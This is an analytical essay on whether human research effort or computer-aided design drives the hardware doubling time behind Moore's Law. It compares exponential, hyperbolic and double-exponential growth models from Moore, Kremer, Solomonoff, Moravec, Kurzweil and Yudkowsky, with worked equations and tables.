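# What sets the hardware doubling time: all of humanity or computer-aided research as the driver of Moore's Law

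## What the hardware doubling time is and why its cause matters

The hardware doubling time is how long a stated measure of computing power takes to double. Computing power has doubled every year or every few years for most of a century, a pattern commonly known as Moore's Law after Gordon Moore, who described the growth of the integrated circuit in 1965. Forecasts of artificial intelligence depend on the doubling time because it determines when a given amount of computation becomes affordable. It is much less clear what sets the doubling time. One view attributes the pace to human thinking, and another to the computers that engineers use to design the next computers. Both can explain a period of steady doubling, but they give very different forecasts.

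### Moore's observation and the quantities that share its name

An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer prints many electronic components, such as transistors and resistors, in one process. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mostly about the cost of these circuits. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each, since they share one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond some number of components, though, fewer of the finished chips work, and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965. That number had grown by a factor of roughly two a year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

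Moore had little evidence. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real data points in Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component, which is not an integrated circuit.

The forecast nonetheless held up, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 meant a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to the cleverness of circuit and device designers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end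 of the decade. By our own rough calculation, the factor of 640 alone is 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years, which is close to his forecast. The doubling time thus depended on several kinds of progress, and Moore expected it to change when one of them ran short.

The name soon spread beyond components. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995), it covers almost anything in the semiconductor industry that plots as a straight line on semi-log paper, as steady exponential growth does. Three of these other quantities matter here, and each can have its own doubling time.

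Price-performance is the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, after allowance for inflation. Even Moore's article of 1965 shows that cost and component count can move at different speeds. He expected the cheapest chip to go from 50 components to about 1,000 in five years, and the cost of each component to fall to a tenth. By our arithmetic the component count then doubles every 1.2 years, while the number of components per dollar doubles every 1.5. (Components per dollar is still only a stand-in for price-performance, since it leaves out how fast the components work.)

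The popular figure of 18 months describes speed per chip. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore attributing it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined a two-year doubling in complexity with the increasing speed of the transistors. A chip can become faster and more expensive at the same time, so this figure does not give the doubling time for price-performance either.

Buyers can raise the world's total installed computing, the capacity of all existing machines, by spending more, without any research. In a 1998 email debate, the programmer Hal Finney took total computer power to grow as the product of Moore's Law and economic growth, which means that the two growth rates add (Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998)). The total can grow very fast when spending surges. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing for AI tripled in 2025. Treating that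 growth as a measure of how quickly chips improve would greatly overstate the progress of research. Price-performance is a closer measure of what hardware research achieves.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

Write V for computing power on whichever measure is in use. If V grows in proportion to its own size, then

dV/dt = gV, with the solution V(t) = V₀e^(gt),

where V₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. Setting V to twice V₀ gives the doubling time, ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. A doubling time of two years therefore means a growth rate of about 0.35, or 35% a year, continuously compounded. Over a full year the gains themselves grow, so V ends the year 41% higher (the square root of two is 1.41). Writers use both percentages for the same growth, and it is easy to confuse them.

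A yearly growth multiple can also be converted to a doubling time. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, which gives a doubling time of nine months, matching the figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Under this equation the doubling time never changes, however large V becomes. Now suppose that the growth rate is itself proportional to V:

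dV/dt = kV², with the solution V(t) = V₀ / (1 − kV₀t).

Here k is a constant, and the time V needs to double from its present value is 1/(2kV). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth. The solution's denominator reaches zero at time 1/(kV₀), where V becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

The table compares the two equations. Both curves start at 1 and first double after two years. We calculated the values using g = 0.347 and k = 0.25.

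| Years from start | V, exponential | Next doubling takes | V, hyperbolic | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 years | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 years | 1.33 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 years | 4 | 6 months |
| 3.5 | 3.36 | 2 years | 8 | 3 months |
| 3.75 | 3.67 | 2 years | 16 | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 4 | 2 years | no finite value | none |

For the first two years, the exponential and hyperbolic curves are never more than about 6% apart, and the hyperbolic one is lower. Measurements of real computers scatter by far more than that. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also noted that a hyperbola might be mistaken for an exponential for part of its course. The doubling time changes only on the hyperbola, and detecting that change takes a record of many doublings.

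The second equation squares V, but Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also solved it for other powers and found a singularity for every power above 1. In his units, with V starting at 1, a power of 2 puts the singularity at time 1 and a power of 1.1 puts it at time 10. It comes later as the power falls towards 1, and at exactly 1 growth is exponential and there is no singularity. He also tried growth only slightly faster than proportional, multiplying V by 1 + log V. V is then an exponential of an exponential, so its doubling time keeps shrinking but V is finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time, if the record contains one, therefore does not by itself imply a singularity.

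### What a singularity in the equation means

A singularity in a growth equation is a date at which the equation gives an infinite value, so the equation must stop describing real growth by then. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares it to the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which physicists take as the limits of those theories. He argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits ordinary past and present growth than on its behaviour at the singularity. That seems right, so the infinity is no reason to reject the hyperbolic equation before looking at the data.

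Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population spanning almost two thousand years, with a typical error of about 7%. Their curve becomes infinite in November 2026. At any point on the curve, the next doubling takes about half the time left before that date, as in the hyperbolic column of the table. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. According to Sandberg, the observed numbers have departed from the curve since 1970, more than half a century before the date when it becomes infinite.

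For hardware, there is a more specific reason to expect the equation to fail early. Both equations treat improvement as continuous, but a better chip has to be designed, manufactured and put to use before it can help anyone design the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-reinforcing progress in AI, calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time". If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into a finite period, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each cycle. For example, if power starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its own power, the successive values are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. Power grows very rapidly and its doubling time collapses, but it remains finite after every generation.

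### What does the growth rate depend on?

The equations describe growth without explaining it. The question is what determines g, and whether V itself is part of the answer.

In the humanity model, human thinking sets the rate of hardware progress. g depends on how many people there are, or how many of them work on the problem, but not on how powerful their computers are.

In the computer-aided model, the computing power available to researchers sets the rate of hardware progress. Better computers speed up research, so g rises as V rises.

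Moravec's 1999 note contains a simple version of each. He called the world's knowledge of how to build computers W and assumed that every equal addition to W multiplies computing power, V, by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). If a constant number of people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially. If computers alone add to W, at a rate proportional to V, then V follows a hyperbola. The equations above follow from his model, although this derivation is ours and not in his note. Since V = exp(W), the rate of change of V is V times the rate of change of W, so the two equations differ only in who is assumed to do the research. Steady human work gives dV/dt = V, and research by computers gives dV/dt = V².

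The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take twenty years on the exponential curve in the table and just under four on the hyperbolic one. If people set the pace, better computers don't change the doubling time until machines can do the researchers' work. Until then, a forecaster can extrapolate from the present doubling time as long as human research effort stays on its current course. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the change that follows in a toy model it credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In that model, once AI supplies the labour behind Moore's Law, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so successive doublings take two years, then one year, then six months.

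If computers set the pace, on the other hand, the feedback does not require artificial researchers. It has been running for as long as engineers have used computers to design computers, so the doubling time should already have been shrinking. If g were strictly proportional to V, a doubling time of two years would fall to about one minute after twenty doublings, by our calculation. Nothing like that has happened, so the strict equation cannot have held over the history of computing. Two kinds of weaker version are worth testing. In one, the growth rate responds only slightly to V. In the other, a combined model, human and machine contributions add together, and the human part has so far been much larger.

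The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in the 1998 debate to the idea that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it. Computer processors had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Progress had also quickened greatly over the hundred thousand years before that, while the processors involved, human brains, ran at the same speed throughout. Finney replied that there might still be too little computer power for its contribution to show. Hanson was discussing the growth of the world economy, not hardware, but the same test applies to hardware. Finney's reply applies too, and it makes the computer-aided view harder to refute, because the doubling time would also be steady if machines had so far done only a small part of the research. The record of computer performance can therefore rule out a strong dependence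 of g on V, but ruling out a weak one also requires knowing how much of the research computers do.

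## The view that all of humanity sets the pace

If computers have so far done only a small part of hardware research, the pace of progress should depend on the people who have done the rest. The humanity model starts from this premise, but its versions differ in how they count those people. Moravec assumed a constant number. An equation by the economist Michael Kremer uses the whole population of the world, while Ray Solomonoff counted only the few thousand people who advance computer science. The three versions make different predictions about how the doubling time should have changed.

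### Why people outside the chip industry might matter

The case for counting everyone rests on what economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, took the point from Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer. Inventing a technology costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same chance of being clever or lucky enough to invent something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Where the inventors live matters little, as long as their ideas eventually spread. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere.

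Computer chips illustrate this argument well. The transistor depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s for reasons that had nothing to do with computers. Manufacturers print circuits using a process derived from photography, on silicon that chemists learned to purify. Buyers of calculators, video games and telephones paid for the factories, and schools on several continents trained the engineers. A count of the chip industry's own researchers would leave out all of these people.

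This view's weak point is that most people do no research. Kremer's argument holds constant the share of resources that goes into research, but a billion farmers without schooling add very little to the printing of circuits. Kremer noted that some poor, populous countries produced little research, and acknowledged that a person's inventiveness might rise with income. World population is therefore at best a proxy for the number of people whose ideas reach chip factories.

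### A constant number of people

Moravec's baseline assumes that a constant number of people work without the help of computers, so in his units dW/dt = 1. Computing power is then V = exp(t), and the doubling time never changes.

This argument depends on Moravec's assumption that V = exp(W). He was thinking of independent innovations. A better sorting method might give the same result with half the computation. RISC, a way of organising a processor, might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and CMOS, a circuit technology, might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, the three would increase computing power by a factor of eight. But Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect.

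He weakened the assumption to see whether the singularity would still occur when computers do the research. The same change affects the human case, although the calculation here is ours. If V = exp(√W), steady human work gives V = exp(√t), and the doubling time continues to lengthen. To keep it constant, the number of people at work has to rise linearly. If V = W, the number has to rise exponentially.

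A fixed doubling time can therefore come from either a constant workforce whose discoveries multiply one another or a growing workforce whose discoveries contribute less and less. Both would produce the same record of computer performance, so distinguishing between them requires counting the researchers.

### When the growth rate follows the population

Kremer made the growth rate of technology equal to the population multiplied by each person's research productivity. In the notation of Sandberg's overview,

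A′ = BLA,

where A is the level of technology, A′ its rate of change, L the population and B the research productivity of one person. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A′/A = BL. While L is constant, A grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / (BL) years. Doubling the population halves the doubling time.

Kremer's A stands for technology of every kind. He did not apply the equation to computers, so reading A as the price-performance of hardware is our own extension. On this reading, if price-performance doubled every four years in a world of three billion people, it would double every two years in a world of six billion.

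If the population grows at a steady percentage, the growth rate BL rises exponentially and A becomes an exponential of an exponential, as in Moravec's equation with the factor 1 + log V. A shrinking doubling time in the record of computing is therefore not by itself evidence that computers have been speeding up research, since population growth could also be the cause.

### Kremer's test on a million years of population

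Nobody measured technology in prehistory, so Kremer used population as evidence of it. He borrowed the assumption of Thomas Malthus that technology limits population. When people learn to produce more, their numbers grow until income per head is back where it started. With a fixed amount of land, Kremer took output to be AL^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, so income per head is A/L^(1−α). If income per head always returns to the same level, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting in A′/A = BL gives

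L′/L = BL/(1−α).

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic equation again. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted that curve to population in 1960 without an economic explanation, and Kremer later supplied one: more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. Only the first half of this loop applies to hardware, because cheaper chips do not noticeably raise the birth rate.

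Kremer compared the growth rate of world population with its size over 37 periods between one million B.C. and 1990. He found that each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.03). If technology advanced independently of the number of people, growth and population size should be unrelated. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the equation requires. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. Growth also rose with population before the industrial revolution, averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 B.C. to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600.

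The end of the last ice age allowed a second test. Around 10,000 B.C., rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, nearly ending contact between them. If people produce technology, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they started with more people. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technological level as by land area. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026, while the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer put the probability of getting this order by chance at 1 in 120.

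Five regions is a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. Kremer's equation also fits their population densities less well than their ranking. When he adjusted it to give the right density for the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the density he was trying to explain.

The long population series has a different problem, which is that other explanations can produce a similar curve. Kremer rejected one in which the growth of technology depends only on its existing level, regardless of population. To match the population record, a doubling of technology would have to make technology grow eight times as fast, but it had roughly doubled since the Second World War without such an acceleration. He was less able to rule out a simple trend over time, and conceded that some exponential functions of the calendar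 year explain population growth so well that population size adds nothing to the explanation. Sandberg also reports that Robin Hanson, using estimates of total world output, got a better fit from a succession of exponential growth periods than from a hyperbola. The comparison is not quite even, because a sum of several exponentials has more constants to adjust.

Kremer's evidence makes it quite likely that more people meant faster progress over thousands of years. It is much weaker evidence about the age of computers, which takes up only the last few of his 37 periods. By then, population growth had begun to fall below his fitted line. At the 1980 population of 4.45 billion, the line gives growth of 2.3% a year by our calculation, but the recorded rate was 1.8%. Kremer attributed the slowdown to rising incomes, which lead people to have fewer children. This breaks the link from technology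 to population, but population could still drive technology as in A′ = BLA.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. With α at two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, his estimates imply that 5.3 billion people would improve technology in general by about 0.9% a year, doubling it about every 75 years (our calculation). Hardware has doubled dozens of times faster. The population equation can describe how the hardware doubling time changes with the number of people, but B, and therefore the doubling time itself, has to be estimated from the hardware record.

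The economist Charles Jones had a more basic objection, in a 1992 paper that Kremer discusses. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, productivity should have grown faster and faster after the war, and it had not. Jones suggested the more general form

A′ = BLA^φ,

which is Kremer's simple equation when φ is 1. When φ is less than 1, the growth rate is BL/A^(1−φ), and it falls as technology advances unless the population keeps rising. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of n/(1−φ). The doubling time then depends on how fast the population is growing, whatever its size. Jones's change does for technology in general what Moravec's weaker assumptions do for computing power: later discoveries count for less, so it takes more people to maintain the pace.

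Kremer accepted the general form and showed that it could fit both the ancient and the modern record. In one example, φ is 0.4 and research output is proportional to L^1.2, so it rises slightly faster than population.

### Solomonoff's community of computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, credited the advance of computer science to a much smaller group, "at most several thousand" creative scientists and engineers. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that a community twice the size would halve it in two years.

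Machines join the community once they can solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. Before that, in the equations, they do nothing to speed up research, however fast they become. Let C be the size of the community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

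C′ = Rx

(log x)′ = AC.

In the first equation, the same money buys more machines as computing gets cheaper. The second is the humanity model, in which the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the size of the community. Here A is a constant, not Kremer's level of technology. If C stayed at 1, x would have to double every four years, so A = ln 2 / 4, or 0.1733.

To combine the two, write the second equation as x′ = ACx and multiply it by R. Since Rx is C′, this becomes Rx′ = ACC′, which integrates to R(x − 1) = A(C² − 1)/2. Substituting for x in the first equation gives

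C′ = R + A(C² − 1)/2.

Once C is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. C reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. At R = 0.1 this takes ten years' spending, and at R = 0.01 it takes a hundred.

| R | Years until the community doubles (our calculation) | Years until the singularity (our calculation) | Years until the singularity (as Solomonoff printed it) |
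|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 21.51 |

The dates printed in the original paper, which Sandberg repeats, are five to seven weeks later than direct integration gives, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. Spending has a surprisingly small effect on the wait, which becomes less than five times as long when spending is cut a hundredfold. With low spending, most of the wait passes at close to the old human pace, while computing becomes cheap enough for a small budget to buy many researchers.

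Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. After forty years of halvings, they would cost 100 million dollars, and spending ten million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1. The equations reach infinity about 11 years later, which he took as a sign that they break down. He thought it likely only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold by then.

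The forty years of steady halving are hard to reconcile with his own second equation, in which the halving time stays at four years only if the number of computer scientists stays the same. The field was growing. If the number of computer scientists doubled in those forty years, the cost should have been halving every two years by the end, even before machines contributed to the research.

It is also uncertain whether progress is proportional to the number of people. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity of one scientist would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share information much better than people can by talking. Human communities may also produce more per person as they grow. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who expected people in larger populations to be more inventive because they have closer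 intellectual contact and can specialise more. But larger communities also duplicate more work, and Kremer's general equation allows for either effect.

### Yudkowsky's argument in discrete steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, put the same idea into a few lines in 1996, which Hutter (2012) quotes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* as a concise statement of what he calls Solomonoff's law. Yudkowsky starts from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Since researchers bring this about, he reasons that it doubles every two years of work, and then that it doubles "every two subjective years of work", meaning two years as the researcher experiences them.

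These are all the same for human researchers, but not for an artificial researcher running on the hardware it improves. Once machines match people, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years.

Yudkowsky's researchers speed up only when a doubling is complete. If they speed up continuously instead, the equation is dV/dt = kV² with k = 0.347, and by our calculation the singularity comes after 2.9 years. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, solves this continuous version for a doubling time of 18 months and gets 2.16 years. In his model too, human engineers of constant intelligence produce exponential growth until machines match them, and growth becomes hyperbolic when the machines take over the engineering.

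The argument assumes that a doubling always costs the same amount of thinking. This is V = exp(W) again, and a good deal depends on it. Suppose that each doubling takes r times as much thought as the one before, while the researchers still become twice as fast. Each interval is then r/2 times the previous one. With r = 1 the total is Yudkowsky's four years, and with r = 1.5 it is eight. With r = 2 the extra speed only just covers the extra work, so speed doubles every two years indefinitely. Above 2 the intervals lengthen even though machines are doing all the research. (These figures are ours.)

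The value of r inferred from past doubling times depends on how the human workforce grew. A steady two-year doubling time would point to r = 1 if the workforce had stayed the same size, and to r = 2 if it had doubled with every doubling of speed. The human period is also limited as evidence about faster or cleverer researchers. Kendiukhov points out that because human intelligence has been constant throughout, a steady growth rate under human engineers is compatible with any relation between an engineer's intelligence and the rate of progress.

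Yudkowsky's second step, from two years to two years of work, also attributes all the progress to people. Those people had better computers for each new doubling. If the computers did part of the work, a doubling required their contribution as well as two years of human thought, and an estimate for artificial researchers would start from a different figure.

### What each version implies about the past

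All of these versions can accommodate a singularity once machines do the research. For the decades when people did it, they predict different things.

| Version | What sets the growth rate | Predicted doubling time in the human period |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's baseline | A constant number of people | Fixed |
| Kremer's equation, applied to hardware | World population | Shrinks in proportion as population grows |
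| Jones's form, with φ below 1 | The growth rate of population, in the long run | Fixed while population growth is steady, longer after it slows |
| Solomonoff's equations | The number of computer scientists | Shrinks in proportion as the field grows |
| Yudkowsky's argument | Human thinking at a constant speed | Fixed |

By Kremer's figures, world population rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5.3 billion in 1990. If his equation applied to hardware, a doubling time of four years in 1950 would have fallen to 1.9 years by 1990. Solomonoff's equation implies a much steeper fall if the community it describes grew faster than the population. For example, when that community was a tenth of its 1985 size, the cost of computing should have taken forty years to halve.

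## The view that computer-aided research sets the pace

In Solomonoff's equations, computers speed up research only once they can replace scientists. The computer-aided model has no such threshold, because engineers already use each generation of computers to design the next.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made an early version of this argument in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity. Sandberg summarises Vinge as saying that design automation already influences progress, especially in computing, and that this creates a strong incentive to automate more design. *The Curve of Capability*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes chip design as one of several technologies behind Moore's Law, and each generation of computers as a tool for designing the next.

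Like the humanity model, this view can apply to a small group or the whole world. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, one participant conceded that Intel's chips have only a minor direct effect on productivity at Intel, but added that they also help the people who write Intel's software tools, design its monitors and keyboards, and post useful material online. On this account, the relevant computing power is the world's, not Intel's. The participant also argued that without such feedback there would be no steady progress. That claim is too strong, because in Moravec's baseline people working without computers produce steady exponential growth.

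### Computers as the only researchers

The purest version leaves people out altogether. In his 1999 note, Moravec kept V = exp(W) from his baseline and let computers alone add to the knowledge W:

V = exp(W)

dW/dt = V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = exp(W). To solve this, collect the terms in W on one side:

exp(−W) dW = dt.

Integrating both sides gives −exp(−W) = t, if we set the clock so that the constant of integration is zero. Then exp(−W) = −t, and therefore

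W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t.

This is the hyperbola again, with time increasing from negative values to the singularity at t = 0. Moravec scaled his quantities to avoid constants, so the unit of time could be a year or a century.

The doubling time halves with every doubling because each doubling of V takes the same amount of new knowledge, and computers that are twice as powerful produce that knowledge in half the time. Yudkowsky reached the same equation in the 2008 comments. He started with an exponential, whose rate of change is e^t, and replaced the time t with the output y. This gives dy/dt = e^y, whose solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. When C is zero, y equals Moravec's W.

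Hanson pointed out in the same discussion that several factors can feed each other's growth in a loop without that growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that the outcome depends on the returns, and that a process with weak enough returns can slow down when its output feeds back into it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's equations include a loop of the kind Hanson described.

### Kurzweil's exponential and double exponential

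Kurzweil set out his equations in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He used Moravec's symbols, with V as calculations per second per unit of cost, which makes it a measure of price-performance. His first assumption is that computing power is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and his second is the same as Moravec's:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V.

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially:

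W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

V is proportional to W, and both double every ln 2 / (c₁c₂). Computers do all the research in this model too, and they get better at it, but the doubling time stays constant because each doubling of computing power doubles both the rate at which new knowledge arrives and the amount of it needed for the next doubling.

Kurzweil did not think that the doubling time had been fixed. He put it at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by 2005, and Moravec's book *Robot* (1998) has a chart of computer performance that also curves upward on a logarithmic scale. To get a shrinking doubling time, Kurzweil added the resources deployed for computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

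N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV.

Substituting for N and V gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. If W starts at W₀, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, meaning an exponential of an exponential. The doubling time halves each time N doubles, which takes ln 2 / c₄ years.

Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential to twentieth-century machines. By our calculation, the growth rate on his fitted curve rises by about 1.2% a year, so the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. If N, the resources deployed for computation, causes this rise, it must also have grown by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. Kurzweil put those resources at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The world would then have been spending nearly 300 billion dollars a year on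 calculation in 1905, when the machines were mechanical adding machines. Actual spending must have grown far faster, so if the growth rate responds to spending at all, it responds much more weakly than in Kurzweil's equation.

He had a second way of getting a double exponential, which does not involve N:

dW/dt = W + W ln W.

Dividing by W gives a growth rate of 1 + ln W, so each doubling of knowledge adds the same amount to the growth rate. Kurzweil justified the logarithm by analogy with the internet. When the number of users doubles, each of them benefits, but the network becomes only somewhat more useful to any one of them. He took its usefulness to one user as log n, where n is the number of users, which makes the total value n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put it at n². (Kurzweil gives the solution as exp(e^t). With W starting at 1 it should be exp(e^t − 1), which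 is smaller by a constant factor and has the same shape.)

Facts about chip manufacture may or may not combine with one another as internet users do, and Kurzweil gives no measurement of either. This matters a great deal because replacing the logarithm with Metcalfe's square gives dW/dt = W², whose solution has a singularity.

### What an addition to knowledge is worth

Moravec and Kurzweil started from much the same observation, that innovations generally multiply one another's effects. Moravec's examples include copper wiring, which allows smaller components, and insulating layers in the silicon, which let circuits switch faster. Kurzweil's include CMOS, pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished) and the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm for analysing signals. Kurzweil acknowledged that innovations generally improve V by a multiple, so he called V = c₁W a conservative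 assumption.

Moravec started from the stronger assumption, V = exp(W), and weakened it. Another reason he thought it too optimistic was that searching a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation. But the singularity remained when he weakened the assumption to V = exp(√W), and even when he used the fourth root of W. It disappeared only at V = W, which is Kurzweil's assumption.

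Taking the square root makes little difference because it hardly slows the feedback. By our calculation, when V = exp(√W), the growth rate of computing power is V/(2 log V). If V rises from a million to a trillion, log V only doubles, so the growth rate still rises 500,000-fold.

Neither man could measure W, and a unit of knowledge has no natural size, so their disagreement is less clear than it looks. If we measure knowledge by U = exp(W) instead, Moravec's first equation becomes V = U, as in Kurzweil's model, and his second becomes dU/dt = V². In these units, the two men agree about what knowledge is worth but disagree about how quickly computers produce it. The computing record can show only how the growth rate of V depends on V, never which description is right. The growth rate is proportional to V in Moravec's computers-only case and independent of V in Kurzweil's simplest case.

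Chess suggests something in between. According to *The Curve of Capability*, each doubling of the computing power behind a chess program adds roughly the same number of rating points, so skill grows linearly as computing power grows exponentially. Go was less regular. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-coded knowledge and did not improve with faster processors. Their successors improved with each doubling only because of a new search method.

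If research is like chess, computers add to knowledge, W, at a rate proportional to log V, where V is computing power. The result depends on how computing power grows with knowledge (these solutions are ours). With Moravec's V = exp(W), log V equals W, so dW/dt = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially and computing power follows a double exponential, without a singularity. With Kurzweil's V = W, dW/dt = log W, and the doubling time eventually gets longer and longer. Nobody has shown that inventing a better transistor resembles playing chess, but the example shows that a computer can contribute to a task at every stage without speeding it up in proportion to its power.

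### How little feedback produces a singularity

In 1999 Moravec knew that setting computing power V equal to knowledge W gives an exponential, and that V = W² gives a singularity. He considered the square because both the power of each computer and the number of computers might grow in proportion to knowledge. He expected the singularity to appear somewhere between V = W and V = W², but found the cases in between hard to solve.

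His note of 2003 followed a discussion with Kurzweil and Vinge about powers between 1 and 2. Moravec wrote a power slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and solved

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x(0) = 1.

We can check his solution by separating the variables, which gives x^(−1−1/n) dx = dt. Integrating from the start gives n(1 − x^(−1/n)) = t, and rearranging gives

x = (n/(n − t))^n.

The denominator reaches zero at t = n, so every power above 1 leads to a singularity. As n grows without limit, the formula approaches e^t.

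If x is computing power, n is the number of doublings needed to halve the doubling time. This is because the growth rate of x is x^(1/n), which doubles only when x has doubled n times. The table gives our calculations for a case in which the next doubling takes two years.

| n | Power of x | Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
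| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 100 | 290 |

If n is 100, hardware must double a hundred times, a factor of about 10^30, before the doubling time halves. Hardware has doubled only dozens of times, so its growth would look very much like an ordinary exponential, even though the equation still ends in a singularity. If n were 10, the doubling time would already have halved several times.

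The logarithmic equations have an equally fine boundary. With a growth rate of 1 + log x, which is Kurzweil's second equation, growth is double exponential. Moravec found that squaring that rate gives x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. Raising the rate to the power (n + 1)/n instead moves the singularity to t = n, as before. He also found that multiplying 1 + log x by 1 + log(1 + log x) gives an exponential of an exponential of an exponential, which is still finite at every date, but that raising the new factor to any power above 1 restores the singularity. No one could distinguish a logarithm from a logarithm raised to the power 1.01 by measuring computers.

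Kurzweil's first double exponential has a different weakness. He avoids a singularity by assuming that the resources N grow exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge W. Sandberg sees no clear reason for this. Knowledge might well enlarge the economy and population that supply the resources, and any such feedback would produce a finite-time singularity. Moravec's solution shows that even weak feedback is enough. If N is proportional to W^(1/n), then dW/dt is proportional to W^((n+1)/n), which still gives a singularity at n = 10, where ten times as much knowledge raises the resources by only 26%.

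Kurzweil's account makes this objection harder to answer. In the appendix, he attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology. Under his law of accelerating returns, as Sandberg reports it, a process also attracts more resources as it becomes more effective. Both claims make N depend on W. Kurzweil could rely instead on the network argument, in which the acceleration comes from knowledge itself and N plays no part, but the acceleration would then depend entirely on the logarithm.

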